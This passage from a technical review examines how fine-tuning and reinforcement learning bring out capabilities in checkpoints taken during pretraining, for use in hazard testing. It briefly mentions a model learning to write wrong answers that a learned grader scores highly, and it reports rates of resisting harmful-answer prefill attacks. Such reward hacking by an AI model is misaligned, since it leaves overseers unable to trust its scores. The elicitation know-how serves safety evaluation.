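| 738,000 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Final checkpoint | −0.5 | 29.0 |

The prompted scores for the group in the last column hardly changed, so the growing gain means that later checkpoints did better after the same fine-tune. Pretraining was improving the model in a way that few-shot prompting could not detect. A flat few-shot curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped improving, including in a hazardous subject.

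However, nearly all of this hidden progress came in the first half of pretraining. After step 342,000, the gain moved between 26 and 30 points with no clear trend. Sun and Dredze write that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning, but their own averages show the reverse for these tasks. They measured the uncertainty from their choice of test questions but did not repeat the fine-tunes with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the order of examples and other chance events in training), so the dip from 30.4 to 26.4 points may be only random variation between runs.

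Their recipe also used a fixed number of epochs, and they acknowledge that checkpoints may learn at different speeds. An early checkpoint could need six epochs to reach the level that a later one reaches in three. The curve would then partly show how fast each checkpoint learns, which matters less to a thief who can train for more epochs.

### Forecasting an ability before prompts reveal it

Some abilities, called emergent abilities, stay near chance for much of training and then begin to improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the fine-tuned scores of weaker models to forecast when prompting would start to work. They fine-tuned the same series of checkpoints with several recipes that differed in the amount of data.

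They measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss L, which falls as the model improves, and described its score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before the ability appears, E is the loss at which it appears, and A is the rate of improvement after that. With more fine-tuning data, the ability appears in weaker models, which have a higher loss. The researchers described this shift as

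E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants that they fitted to the results. To forecast when prompting would work, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

With the invented values k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7, the ability appears at a loss of 2.14 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples and at 2.00 after fine-tuning on 400. A prompt with six examples should start to work at about 1.79. A developer whose model is at 1.95 would not see the ability when prompting, but could tell from the fine-tunes that it was close.

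Snell and colleagues fitted the constants to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, which had near-chance scores with prompts. They checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the true loss (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). They then left out the best of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could look:

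| Test | Ability tested | How far ahead, in pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. A developer could therefore forecast the end of a run from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through if forecasts hold over a fourfold range of compute, but would have to wait until halfway if they hold over only a twofold range.

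These figures are the best cases. On GSM8K, one forecast succeeded, but a later one with more training compute failed. The researchers could recognise the failure because they knew the answer, which a developer watching a new model would not know.

The 0.1-nat tolerance also allows a large error in compute, as the researchers' most ambitious forecast shows. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on APPS, a difficult programming test on which the prompted models solved at most 0.16% of problems. They predicted that prompting would begin to work once loss fell by about another 0.15 nats. They estimated that this would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with an uncertainty range of 250 to 500 billion. The central estimate is more than four times the size of the largest LLaMA 2 model. Nobody has trained such a model on the same data, so the forecast remains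 untested.

Applying the method to a hazardous subject would require suitable training examples, though the smallest fine-tunes, which provide much of the information, often need only a few hundred. Agent tasks may be harder. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a single task may help less when a model has to combine many skills. A change in the pretraining data would also disrupt the forecast, because losses on different data are not comparable. To compare two OpenLLaMA series trained on different data, Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both on the same separate text.

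Forecasting when ordinary prompting will work helps a developer plan safeguards for a release. The forecast is less relevant to theft of the weights, because if a fine-tuned copy can already do the task, anyone who has them and similar training data could make such a copy.

### Why more pretraining can lower the score

A model's score after fine-tuning may fall even while the base model is improving. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found this in OLMo-1B. They fine-tuned its checkpoints on assistant conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each and averaging three runs. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended replies, and about 2% lower on ARC's science questions. Overall, it performed like a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

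To find out why, the researchers trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights and measured how much worse it predicted ordinary text. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first, the improvement from further pretraining outweighed this growing damage, but with a high enough learning rate the damage eventually became larger than the improvement. Performance on the fine-tuned task could then decline too.

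A fixed recipe can therefore do more damage to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. If a developer picks a learning rate that suits an early checkpoint and uses it throughout, the late checkpoints may seem to have stopped improving. A lower rate reduces the damage but may also leave the model less able to learn the new format. Trying several rates at each checkpoint may not be enough, since Springer and colleagues did this and still saw OLMo-1B decline.

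The falling learning rate may explain part of that decline. The public OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so they differed in how settled their weights were as well as in how much text they had seen. The small models avoided this problem because each had a complete learning-rate schedule. Qi and colleagues also avoided it with larger, 1-billion-parameter models, which they pretrained on between 20 billion and 320 billion tokens and then gave the same extra mathematics data and the same fine-tune. Going from 80 billion to 320 billion tokens raised the average single-attempt mathematics score only from 12.1% to 14.1%. In other subjects, the share of problems solved in sixteen attempts fell from 55.7% to 54.4%, a change small enough to be noise.

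The extent of the harm in frontier models is unknown. OLMo-1B at 3 trillion tokens was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues found no decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on the same amount of text, or about 430 tokens per parameter. Larger models usually have fewer training tokens per parameter, which may protect them, but two models are too few to establish a safe ratio.

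Larger models can also improve abruptly under a fixed recipe. With 80 billion tokens of pretraining, Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 11.3% in mathematics, slightly below the 1-billion-parameter model. With 160 billion tokens, the larger model scored 22.0%, while the smaller model's score was almost unchanged at 12.8%. The earlier results alone would have given a tester no reason to expect the larger model to do better than the smaller one.

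### Two checkpoints, 400 billion tokens apart

Wen and colleagues, who found the sudden collapses on misleading arithmetic prompts, also fine-tuned two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B in the same way on worked mathematics solutions. They chose one at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done consistently well on their prompts and one at 4.9 trillion that had done badly. They then tested both on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%.

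The result is relevant to hazard testing because the fine-tuning covered one subject and the test covered others. A tester might likewise fine-tune on harmless questions and then ask about dangerous chemistry, and could get a misleadingly low score by choosing the wrong checkpoint. The gap in GPQA scores also appeared in a much larger model than OLMo-1B. The researchers say that further pretraining and mid-training improved performance on the kind of problems used in fine-tuning but did not improve transfer to other reasoning.

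The evidence for a real difference is moderate. The researchers selected these two checkpoints because they were far apart on the prompts, so 6.5 points is not the typical gap between neighbours. But they chose them before the GPQA test, which makes the result more convincing than picking the largest of many gaps afterwards. When they tested further checkpoints around these two, the one at 4.5 trillion tokens remained the best. They do not state how many fine-tuning seeds they used for this comparison. Neither model did well on GPQA, where guessing would earn 25%. If they used the test's 198-question subset with one answer per question, the difference would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, treating the two sets of results as independent.

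The same recipe can also change behaviour in opposite directions at different checkpoints. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on insecure code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. After a general fine-tune that included safety examples, the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks that supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, compared with 21% for the 4.9-trillion-token checkpoint. If a hazard test counts refusals as failures, differences like this could be mistaken for differences in knowledge.

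### How many runs does a reliable comparison need?

The number of seeds depends on the difference d that the tester wants to detect and the standard deviation s of the scores when the same fine-tune is repeated. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

n = 15.7 × (s/d)²

runs at each of the two checkpoints. Rounded up, this gives:

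| Real difference between checkpoints | s = 1 point | s = 2 points | s = 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 runs | 16 runs | 63 runs |
| 6.5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 6 runs |
| 38 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

The formula gives slightly low values when n is small, and estimating s takes more than one run. Three runs per checkpoint is a sensible minimum, with about five at one checkpoint beforehand to estimate s. A rise as large as ZGCM-1's on MATH-500 would be detectable above almost any noise between runs. A gap of 6.5 points might need six or more runs, and a two-point decline like OLMo-1B's could need many more than three.

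More seeds cannot show whether a recipe happens to suit one checkpoint better than another, because every run uses the same recipe. The tester also needs to vary the recipe. Three learning rates and two datasets give six recipes, and three seeds for each make 18 runs per checkpoint. If the two checkpoints were equal and each recipe favoured one or the other at random, all six recipes would favour the same checkpoint only about 3% of the time, compared with about 6% for five recipes. Six is therefore a reasonable minimum. Similar learning rates tend to give similar results, though, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

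A developer can fine-tune each checkpoint once, look for unexpected rises and falls, and run all 18 fine-tunes only at the checkpoints that affect a decision, since running them at every checkpoint would be wasteful. The full set should also be run at the neighbouring checkpoints on either side, because a sudden drop may disappear within 20 billion tokens.

The number of test questions also limits how precisely the tester can measure a checkpoint. With 100 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is about five points. Repeating the fine-tune with new seeds cannot remove this error, because every copy answers the same 100 questions. Many hazardous subjects have few good questions, so a tester may learn more by writing new ones than by running more seeds.

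## What does a short reinforcement-learning run bring out?

Reinforcement learning requires only questions and a way to score the checkpoint's own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires good answers for the checkpoint to copy. A tester can therefore use reinforcement learning in subjects where someone can check an answer but nobody has written thousands of examples. It doesn't work if the checkpoint never succeeds, because there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

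Most published runs used mathematics problems, and nearly all were long, so they are weaker evidence about a brief test than their headline results suggest.

### How GRPO works

Many of these runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how well an attempt will score. GRPO saves that expense by comparing several attempts at the same question. Each step runs as follows:

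1. The model writes a group of G answers to each question in a batch.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

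Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, the program maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the program gains nothing from making a token in a successful answer more than 1.2 times as probable before it collects new answers. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

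Take a question with 16 answers, of which one is correct. The mean reward is 1/16 = 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375) = 0.242. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, or about 3.9, and each wrong answer has −0.0625/0.242, or about −0.26. The single success therefore carries as much weight as the 15 failures combined. Other results give these advantages:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
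|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none wrong |

If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group gives no signal about how to do better. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as in the version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

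Some researchers want to drop the division by the standard deviation because it favours questions on which nearly all the answers receive the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, points out that questions with only a few correct answers would then count for less. If a question's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its 16 advantages, a question with one success has 48% of the weight of a question with eight when the division is kept, and 23% when it is dropped. Testers looking for rare abilities are therefore better off keeping the division.

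### Why RL can miss a rare ability

If a model succeeds at a question with probability s on each attempt, a group of G answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^G. The last column of the table applies this formula to a short run of 20 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for a total of 640 groups.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success | Expected number in the 20-step run |
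|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | 99.9% | 521 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 95 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 1 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model learns nothing about the task from about 630 of the 640 groups. After the run, this checkpoint might score no better than one that could not do the task at all. But an attacker who can check results automatically could still make good use of that success rate, since 3,000 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

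A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but it takes more compute. At a success rate of 1%, 320 attempts split into 64 groups of five give an average of 3.1 groups with a success, while the same attempts split into five groups of 64 give only 2.4. Bansal and colleagues compared these two group sizes on OLMo2 1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model. Both led to similar final scores, but groups of five needed much less compute, especially on questions the model had found hard. Their "hard" questions included some that the model answered correctly 12.5% of the time, so the experiment does not show which group size is better for much rarer successes.

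Rewards for correct formatting can hide the lack of a training signal from correct answers. If all 16 answers are wrong but eight are in the right format and earn 0.1, the mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.05. The advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as if half of the answers had been correct. The average reward will rise as the model learns the format, even if its mathematics does not improve. A tester should therefore plot the share of correct answers separately from the reward.

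### RL throughout a small pretraining run

Bansal and colleagues also ran the most direct test of RL on base checkpoints. They pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them from a mathematics collection. They then trained copies of its checkpoints on questions similar to GSM8K's school problems, using several methods:

- GRPO alone, with 32 attempts per question and no worked solutions
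- supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution per question
- supervised fine-tuning on every available solution, about 23 per question
- supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO

GRPO alone worked from 4 billion pretraining tokens onwards, while a common rule recommends roughly 20 billion for a model of this size. At 4 billion tokens, it raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. The trained model also no longer needed solved examples in the prompt. By 10 billion tokens, GRPO alone matched fine-tuning followed by GRPO on pass@1, and it did better than fine-tuning with one solution per question.

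Fine-tuning on all 23 solutions to each question gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than GRPO, and adding GRPO afterwards gave the best pass@1. A tester who has many varied solutions should fine-tune on them. In a hazardous subject, however, that many expert solutions would be very hard to obtain, and RL needs only a final answer that someone can check.

Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, GRPO failed with some random seeds, and the reported scores for these checkpoints come from successful runs. Bansal and colleagues show one successful and one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, with nearly identical rewards on the training questions. On held-out questions, the failed run reached a reward of only 10%, all of it for formatting. Its pass@1 on GSM8K barely rose, and its pass@32 fell. These failures had disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

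A tester who ran RL once on an early checkpoint could therefore wrongly conclude that the ability was absent. If half of all seeds failed, four runs with different seeds would all miss the ability about 6% of the time. Held-out questions are essential because the training reward did not reveal these failures.

Direct RL was less effective on the harder MATH problems. It still improved the checkpoints, but throughout pretraining they scored below checkpoints that had first been through fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, each of which meant pretraining a new model from scratch:

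| Change to pretraining | Effect on the base model's MATH score | Effect on the gain from RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, same data | Higher | Little change |
| 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics, same model size | Not the focus of the comparison | Much larger |

With the extra data from the OLMo 3 training mixture, direct RL matched fine-tuning on one solution per question. Bansal and colleagues conclude that relevant pretraining data affects the gain from RL more than model size does. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the extra tokens also made the run 20% longer and included worked solutions to MATH-style problems. Training a third model with 10 billion extra tokens of ordinary text would separate the effect of mathematics data from that of a longer run.

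If the conclusion holds for other subjects, RL could bring out strong mathematics but weak virology from the same checkpoint simply because its pretraining data contained far more mathematics. The weak virology result would no longer apply once someone continued pretraining the checkpoint on virology papers.

Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When GRPO followed supervised fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Researchers disagree about whether a higher pass@32 means that RL has created a new ability. The order of training matters to testers because it affects which problems the model can solve within a few dozen attempts.

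On six tests outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL left it almost unchanged. RL is therefore less likely to damage the knowledge that a tester wants to measure. But RL on mathematics brought out no extra capability in those other subjects, so a tester probably needs RL questions close to the hazardous task.

Bansal and colleagues combined RL with fine-tuning by averaging one update from each at every step. Among the methods that used one solution per question, this gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint they tested, without lowering scores on the other tests. Its pass@1 was lower than that of either method alone, so it is more useful to an attacker who can check many attempts than to one who has a single chance.

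None of these runs was short. Bansal and colleagues trained until scores stopped improving, to compare what each method could achieve with enough compute. Their GRPO runs took several days, compared with a few hours for fine-tuning. The rise from 2% to 18% therefore shows how much an early checkpoint can improve with long RL training, and a short run might have produced a much smaller gain.

### RL on finished base models

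The best-known case of RL without prior fine-tuning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its finished base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek used a short template to prompt the model for reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags. Simple programs checked whether the answer was correct and whether the tags were in place.

On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists 71.0% for single attempts.

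The run had 10,400 steps. In each step, the model gave 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 tokens after that. Accuracy jumped when the limit rose, more than three-quarters of the way through the run. A tester who stopped earlier or kept the lower limit would have missed that gain.

The base model was also a favourable starting point. If it had had a 15.6% chance of success on every training question, about 93% of its first groups would have contained at least one correct answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced passages reconsidering its work, a behaviour that DeepSeek had highlighted in R1-Zero during RL. The paper also found that Qwen2.5 base models, which many RL studies use, reason well without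 any prompt template, and it suggests that pretraining may have favoured this. Results from these models may therefore be a poor guide to a stable-phase checkpoint.

Even from the same base model, different training methods can give very different results. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists these AIME 2024 scores for models built from Qwen2.5-32B-Base:

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's RL run | 47.0% |
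| DAPO, another RL method | 50.0% |
| SRPO, another RL method | 50.0% |
| VAPO, another RL method | 60.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% |

The best RL method scored 13.4 points higher than DeepSeek's run, a difference of about four of the test's 30 problems. A tester who tried only one RL method could therefore considerably underestimate the checkpoint's abilities. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers scored even higher, although those answers may have taught the model things it did not know. Someone who stole a checkpoint could do the same if they had access to a stronger model.

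*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports significant improvements from applying RL directly to diverse open base models. The results depended on the reward design, the difficulty of the questions and the model's initial abilities. A failed run may therefore mean that the questions were too hard for that checkpoint, which a tester can check by adding easier questions on the same subject.

Mid-training can make a base model much more suitable for RL. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the OctoThinker project gave two stages of mid-training to Llama models that had responded poorly to RL. After RL, they matched Qwen models in mathematics. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding about added mathematics data. A disappointing RL result from a stable-phase checkpoint can therefore become out of date as soon as mid-training begins.

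### What has to be in the checkpoint already

Theoretical work has tried to define how likely a good answer must be before training can bring it out. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare the probability of an answer y to a question x under two distributions. One, π, is the distribution that the pretraining text came from, and the other, π̂, is the model's own. They define

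Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, for answers y drawn from π

Cov_N is the share of answers that are at least N times less probable under the model than under π, so a low value is good. Suppose a correct solution has a probability of 20% under π and 0.1% under the model. The ratio is 200, so the model covers this solution at N = 1,000 but not at N = 100.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a grader selects the best. For GRPO, they say only that researchers think it needs some form of coverage. This gives some theoretical support for using repeated sampling as an early indicator of performance after RL, but doesn't guarantee that a particular run will succeed.

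Coverage can also get worse while the loss improves. The loss reflects the average of ln(π/π̂) over all answers, whereas coverage depends on how many answers have a very high ratio. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the average kept improving but coverage sometimes declined. By comparing checkpoints against each other, their method selected a checkpoint with better pass@N than the one with the best average. A developer who starts RL only from the latest checkpoint, or the one with the lowest loss, could therefore miss a checkpoint with better pass@N.

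The theory assumes that the pretraining data itself covers the task, which may not be true of a rare hazardous skill. In one of the paper's simplest examples, an outcome occurs with a small probability in the data. If that probability is 0.1% and a model trains on 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the outcome. A model that copies the observed frequencies would then give the outcome zero probability, and no amount of sampling could produce it. Its Cov_N would still be only 0.1%, which looks excellent.

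Real language models generalise between similar texts and rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. But the example shows why good coverage of text in general is no evidence of good coverage of virology text. The tester has to measure success rates on the hazardous tasks themselves, or on harmless tasks that require the same skills.

Bansal and colleagues cite this paper and *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) for the argument that a base model must reach a minimum capability before RL helps. In their own results, that minimum is surprisingly low for school mathematics, at 4 billion tokens of pretraining. The weaker results on MATH and the failed seeds suggest that the minimum varies with task difficulty and that results are unreliable close to it.

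### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model usually has to get many steps right before it earns any reward, so successes are rarer. The ASAP results with the SWE-agent scaffold give an idea of how much signal RL would have at the start. If Qwen3-30B-A3B's eight attempts at each software problem had been the first groups in a GRPO run, 24% of the groups would have contained both successes and failures, and the other 76% would have given no signal. For MiMo-V2.5, which solved 59% of the problems at least once and 16% every time, 43% of the groups would have contained both.

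These finished base models therefore succeed at ordinary software tasks often enough for RL to begin. An earlier checkpoint might not, and success would probably be much rarer on a difficult cyberattack. No published study appears to have run RL on agent tasks directly from mid-pretraining checkpoints.

Developers who build agents from finished base models often fine-tune them before reinforcement learning (RL). *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes an agent built this way from the base version of Qwen3-8B. Its RL stage also rewarded intermediate actions, so even a failed attempt could give useful feedback. In a cybersecurity test, a similar scheme could reward partial progress on a practice network.

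*CM2* (2026) replaces a single pass-or-fail reward with a checklist of small yes-or-no criteria. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter base model, used 8,000 examples for RL and had a language model simulate the tools. The agent scored 8 to 12 points higher on three tests of tool use than a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. A tester who stopped after fine-tuning would have missed a substantial part of what the agent could do. The comparison does not show what RL would have achieved without any fine-tuning.

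Fine-tuning before RL can make the first successes more common, but Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, report that very long fine-tuning can reduce how much a model later gains from RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* similarly warns that starting from a conventionally fine-tuned model may limit how its reasoning develops. A tester can sensibly try RL on the base checkpoint first, then add a short fine-tune if nearly all the groups fail.

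RL needs a reliable grader, which is a further obstacle in biology because no program can check whether a laboratory procedure would work. A tester could use a language model as the grader, but the trained model might then learn to write incorrect answers that the grader scores highly. DeepSeek found learned graders vulnerable to this problem in long RL runs, so it did not use them for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks.

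### How much a short run can show

Singhal and colleagues tested a very short RL run on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion for each token. They compared a version without mid-training to one with 100 billion tokens of it. Both versions had then been through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens. The RL run had 20 GRPO steps, each with 16 attempts at 256 tasks, and covered 14 kinds of task, including tool use and programming. The table gives pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified:

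| Version | Before RL | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mid-training | 61.2% | 60.4% | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| With mid-training | 63.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 63.0% |

Neither version improved, but Singhal and colleagues state that 20 steps are too few to measure a gain from RL. They used the run only to check whether the advantage from mid-training would persist early in RL. It did on this test, although they ran only one seed and warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. The run had about 82,000 attempts, while R1-Zero's had 65 times as many, and the learning rate was still rising during the first ten steps.

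The lack of improvement is more striking because the researchers had chosen tasks that should give a strong signal, keeping only those on which each version sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This filtering saves compute, but it can remove the tasks that would reveal the rare abilities a safety tester most wants to find. A filter that used 16 attempts per task would discard about 98% of the tasks with a success rate of 0.1%. Testers who filter this way should report how many tasks they removed and make more attempts at some of them.

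This experiment leaves open whether 20 steps of RL would help a base checkpoint, because fine-tuning had already taught both versions to use tools and follow the required format. A base checkpoint would still make many simple tool-use and formatting errors, which RL might correct quickly. Testing this would require the same short run on a base checkpoint, with format and correctness scored separately.

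A longer run in *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows how much an early stop can miss. The table gives a small model's average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems at several points during RL:

| RL steps | AMC23 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.50% | 13.79% |
| 400 | 24.67% | 19.50% |
| 500 | 21.82% | 18.03% |
| 700 | 27.55% | 20.84% |
| 1,000 | 31.13% | 24.72% |

Accuracy after 100 steps was less than 60% of the accuracy after 1,000. Both scores also fell between steps 400 and 500, so a tester who stopped at the first decline would have missed most of the later improvement.

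More attempts per problem could have made up for much of the training that a short run leaves out. On AMC23, the model's pass@64 was 76% after 100 steps and 77% after 1,000. The additional training made correct answers more frequent but hardly changed the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. A tester limited to a short RL run should therefore sample the resulting model many times on each task.

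## Does training a checkpoint reveal an ability or teach it?

Suppose a checkpoint fails a virology test, then passes after a short fine-tune on virology questions. The checkpoint may have already learned the material in pretraining and needed the fine-tune only to use it, or it may have learned the material from the fine-tuning questions. The final score would be the same in both cases. The same uncertainty affects most of the large gains from fine-tuning and RL, including those that Bansal and colleagues obtained from early checkpoints.

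### What a model can already reach

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours that a model can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training. They define elicitation as training that makes those behaviours more reliable, and creation as training that adds to them. The training method does not show which has happened. Supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if the examples come from a stronger model, and RL may only elicit one.

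They distinguish four situations:

- The model often produces the behaviour, and training makes it steadier.
- The behaviour turns up only in a large number of samples, and training makes it common.
- The behaviour needs a long chain of unlikely steps, so the model also needs search, tools or rewards for partial progress.
- The model cannot produce the behaviour at all without new information.

A formula shows how RL can make a rare behaviour common. With a drift penalty of strength β, like the one in GRPO, the ideal result of training a model with the starting distribution p₀ is

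q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where R is the reward for answer y to question x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a success rate of s becomes

s × e^(1/β) / (s × e^(1/β) + 1 − s)

With β = 0.1, a success rate of one in 10,000 rises to 69%, while one in 100 million rises only to 0.02%. The first increase would look like a sudden new ability, although training had only reweighted answers the model already gave. A real run may fall far short of this ideal if it samples few successes.

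The criterion depends heavily on how many samples the tester allows. If a checkpoint solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.8% in eight attempts, 23% in 256, and 98% in 4,096. A tester who drew eight samples before training would probably conclude that the training created the ability, while one who drew 4,096 would conclude that it elicited the ability. With no limit on samples, nothing would count as creation, because language models give almost every string of text some probability.

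Li and Liu accept this, and describe reachability as relative to the model, the sampling method, the grader and the compute budget. Their paper is an argument without experiments and gives no rule for choosing the budget. A tester can at least state the budget used. For example, no success in 4,096 attempts means, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.07%. The sensible budget also varies with the hazard, because some attempts are much easier to check than others. For someone working in a laboratory, a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 60% is in practice a new ability, even if it counts as elicitation under the criterion.

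### The dispute over RL

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL, allowing many attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Llama and Qwen base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. In a separate run, RL raised the single-attempt success rate on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

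Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Coding tests, where guessing rarely works, showed the same crossover. Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model could already produce the RL model's reasoning. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on coverage, since it includes a comparison of answer probabilities on only two problems.

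An average score can hide that a model has become able to solve some questions and unable to solve others. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sorted each question by which versions of a model had solved it at least once. Most of their comparisons used between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, but the one with OLMo-2 used 256.

| Model after RL | Solved by both versions | Only after RL | Only before RL | Solved by neither |
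|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains in every model. Some of both are due to chance, because a question the model can barely solve within the sampling budget may yield a success in one round of sampling and none in the next. But an unchanged model tested twice would show roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so chance can't explain the imbalance between 175 losses and 48 gains. It may still account for some of the gains.

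The same study also contains some evidence that training can teach an ability. On three kinds of puzzle, an RL model kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts tried. The ProRL paper had reported that long RL runs extend what a model can solve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim about RL with a curriculum. Bansal and colleagues found that direct RL on their base checkpoints raised pass@32 on school mathematics, although the untrained checkpoints might have caught up with more attempts.

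These studies are only a rough guide to a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining. The ProRL models started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which left less for RL to add. Yue and colleagues used finished base models for mathematics and leave open whether models trained with much larger RL runs would outperform them. Their models were also small by the standards of October 2026, and none of the tests involved hazardous subjects.

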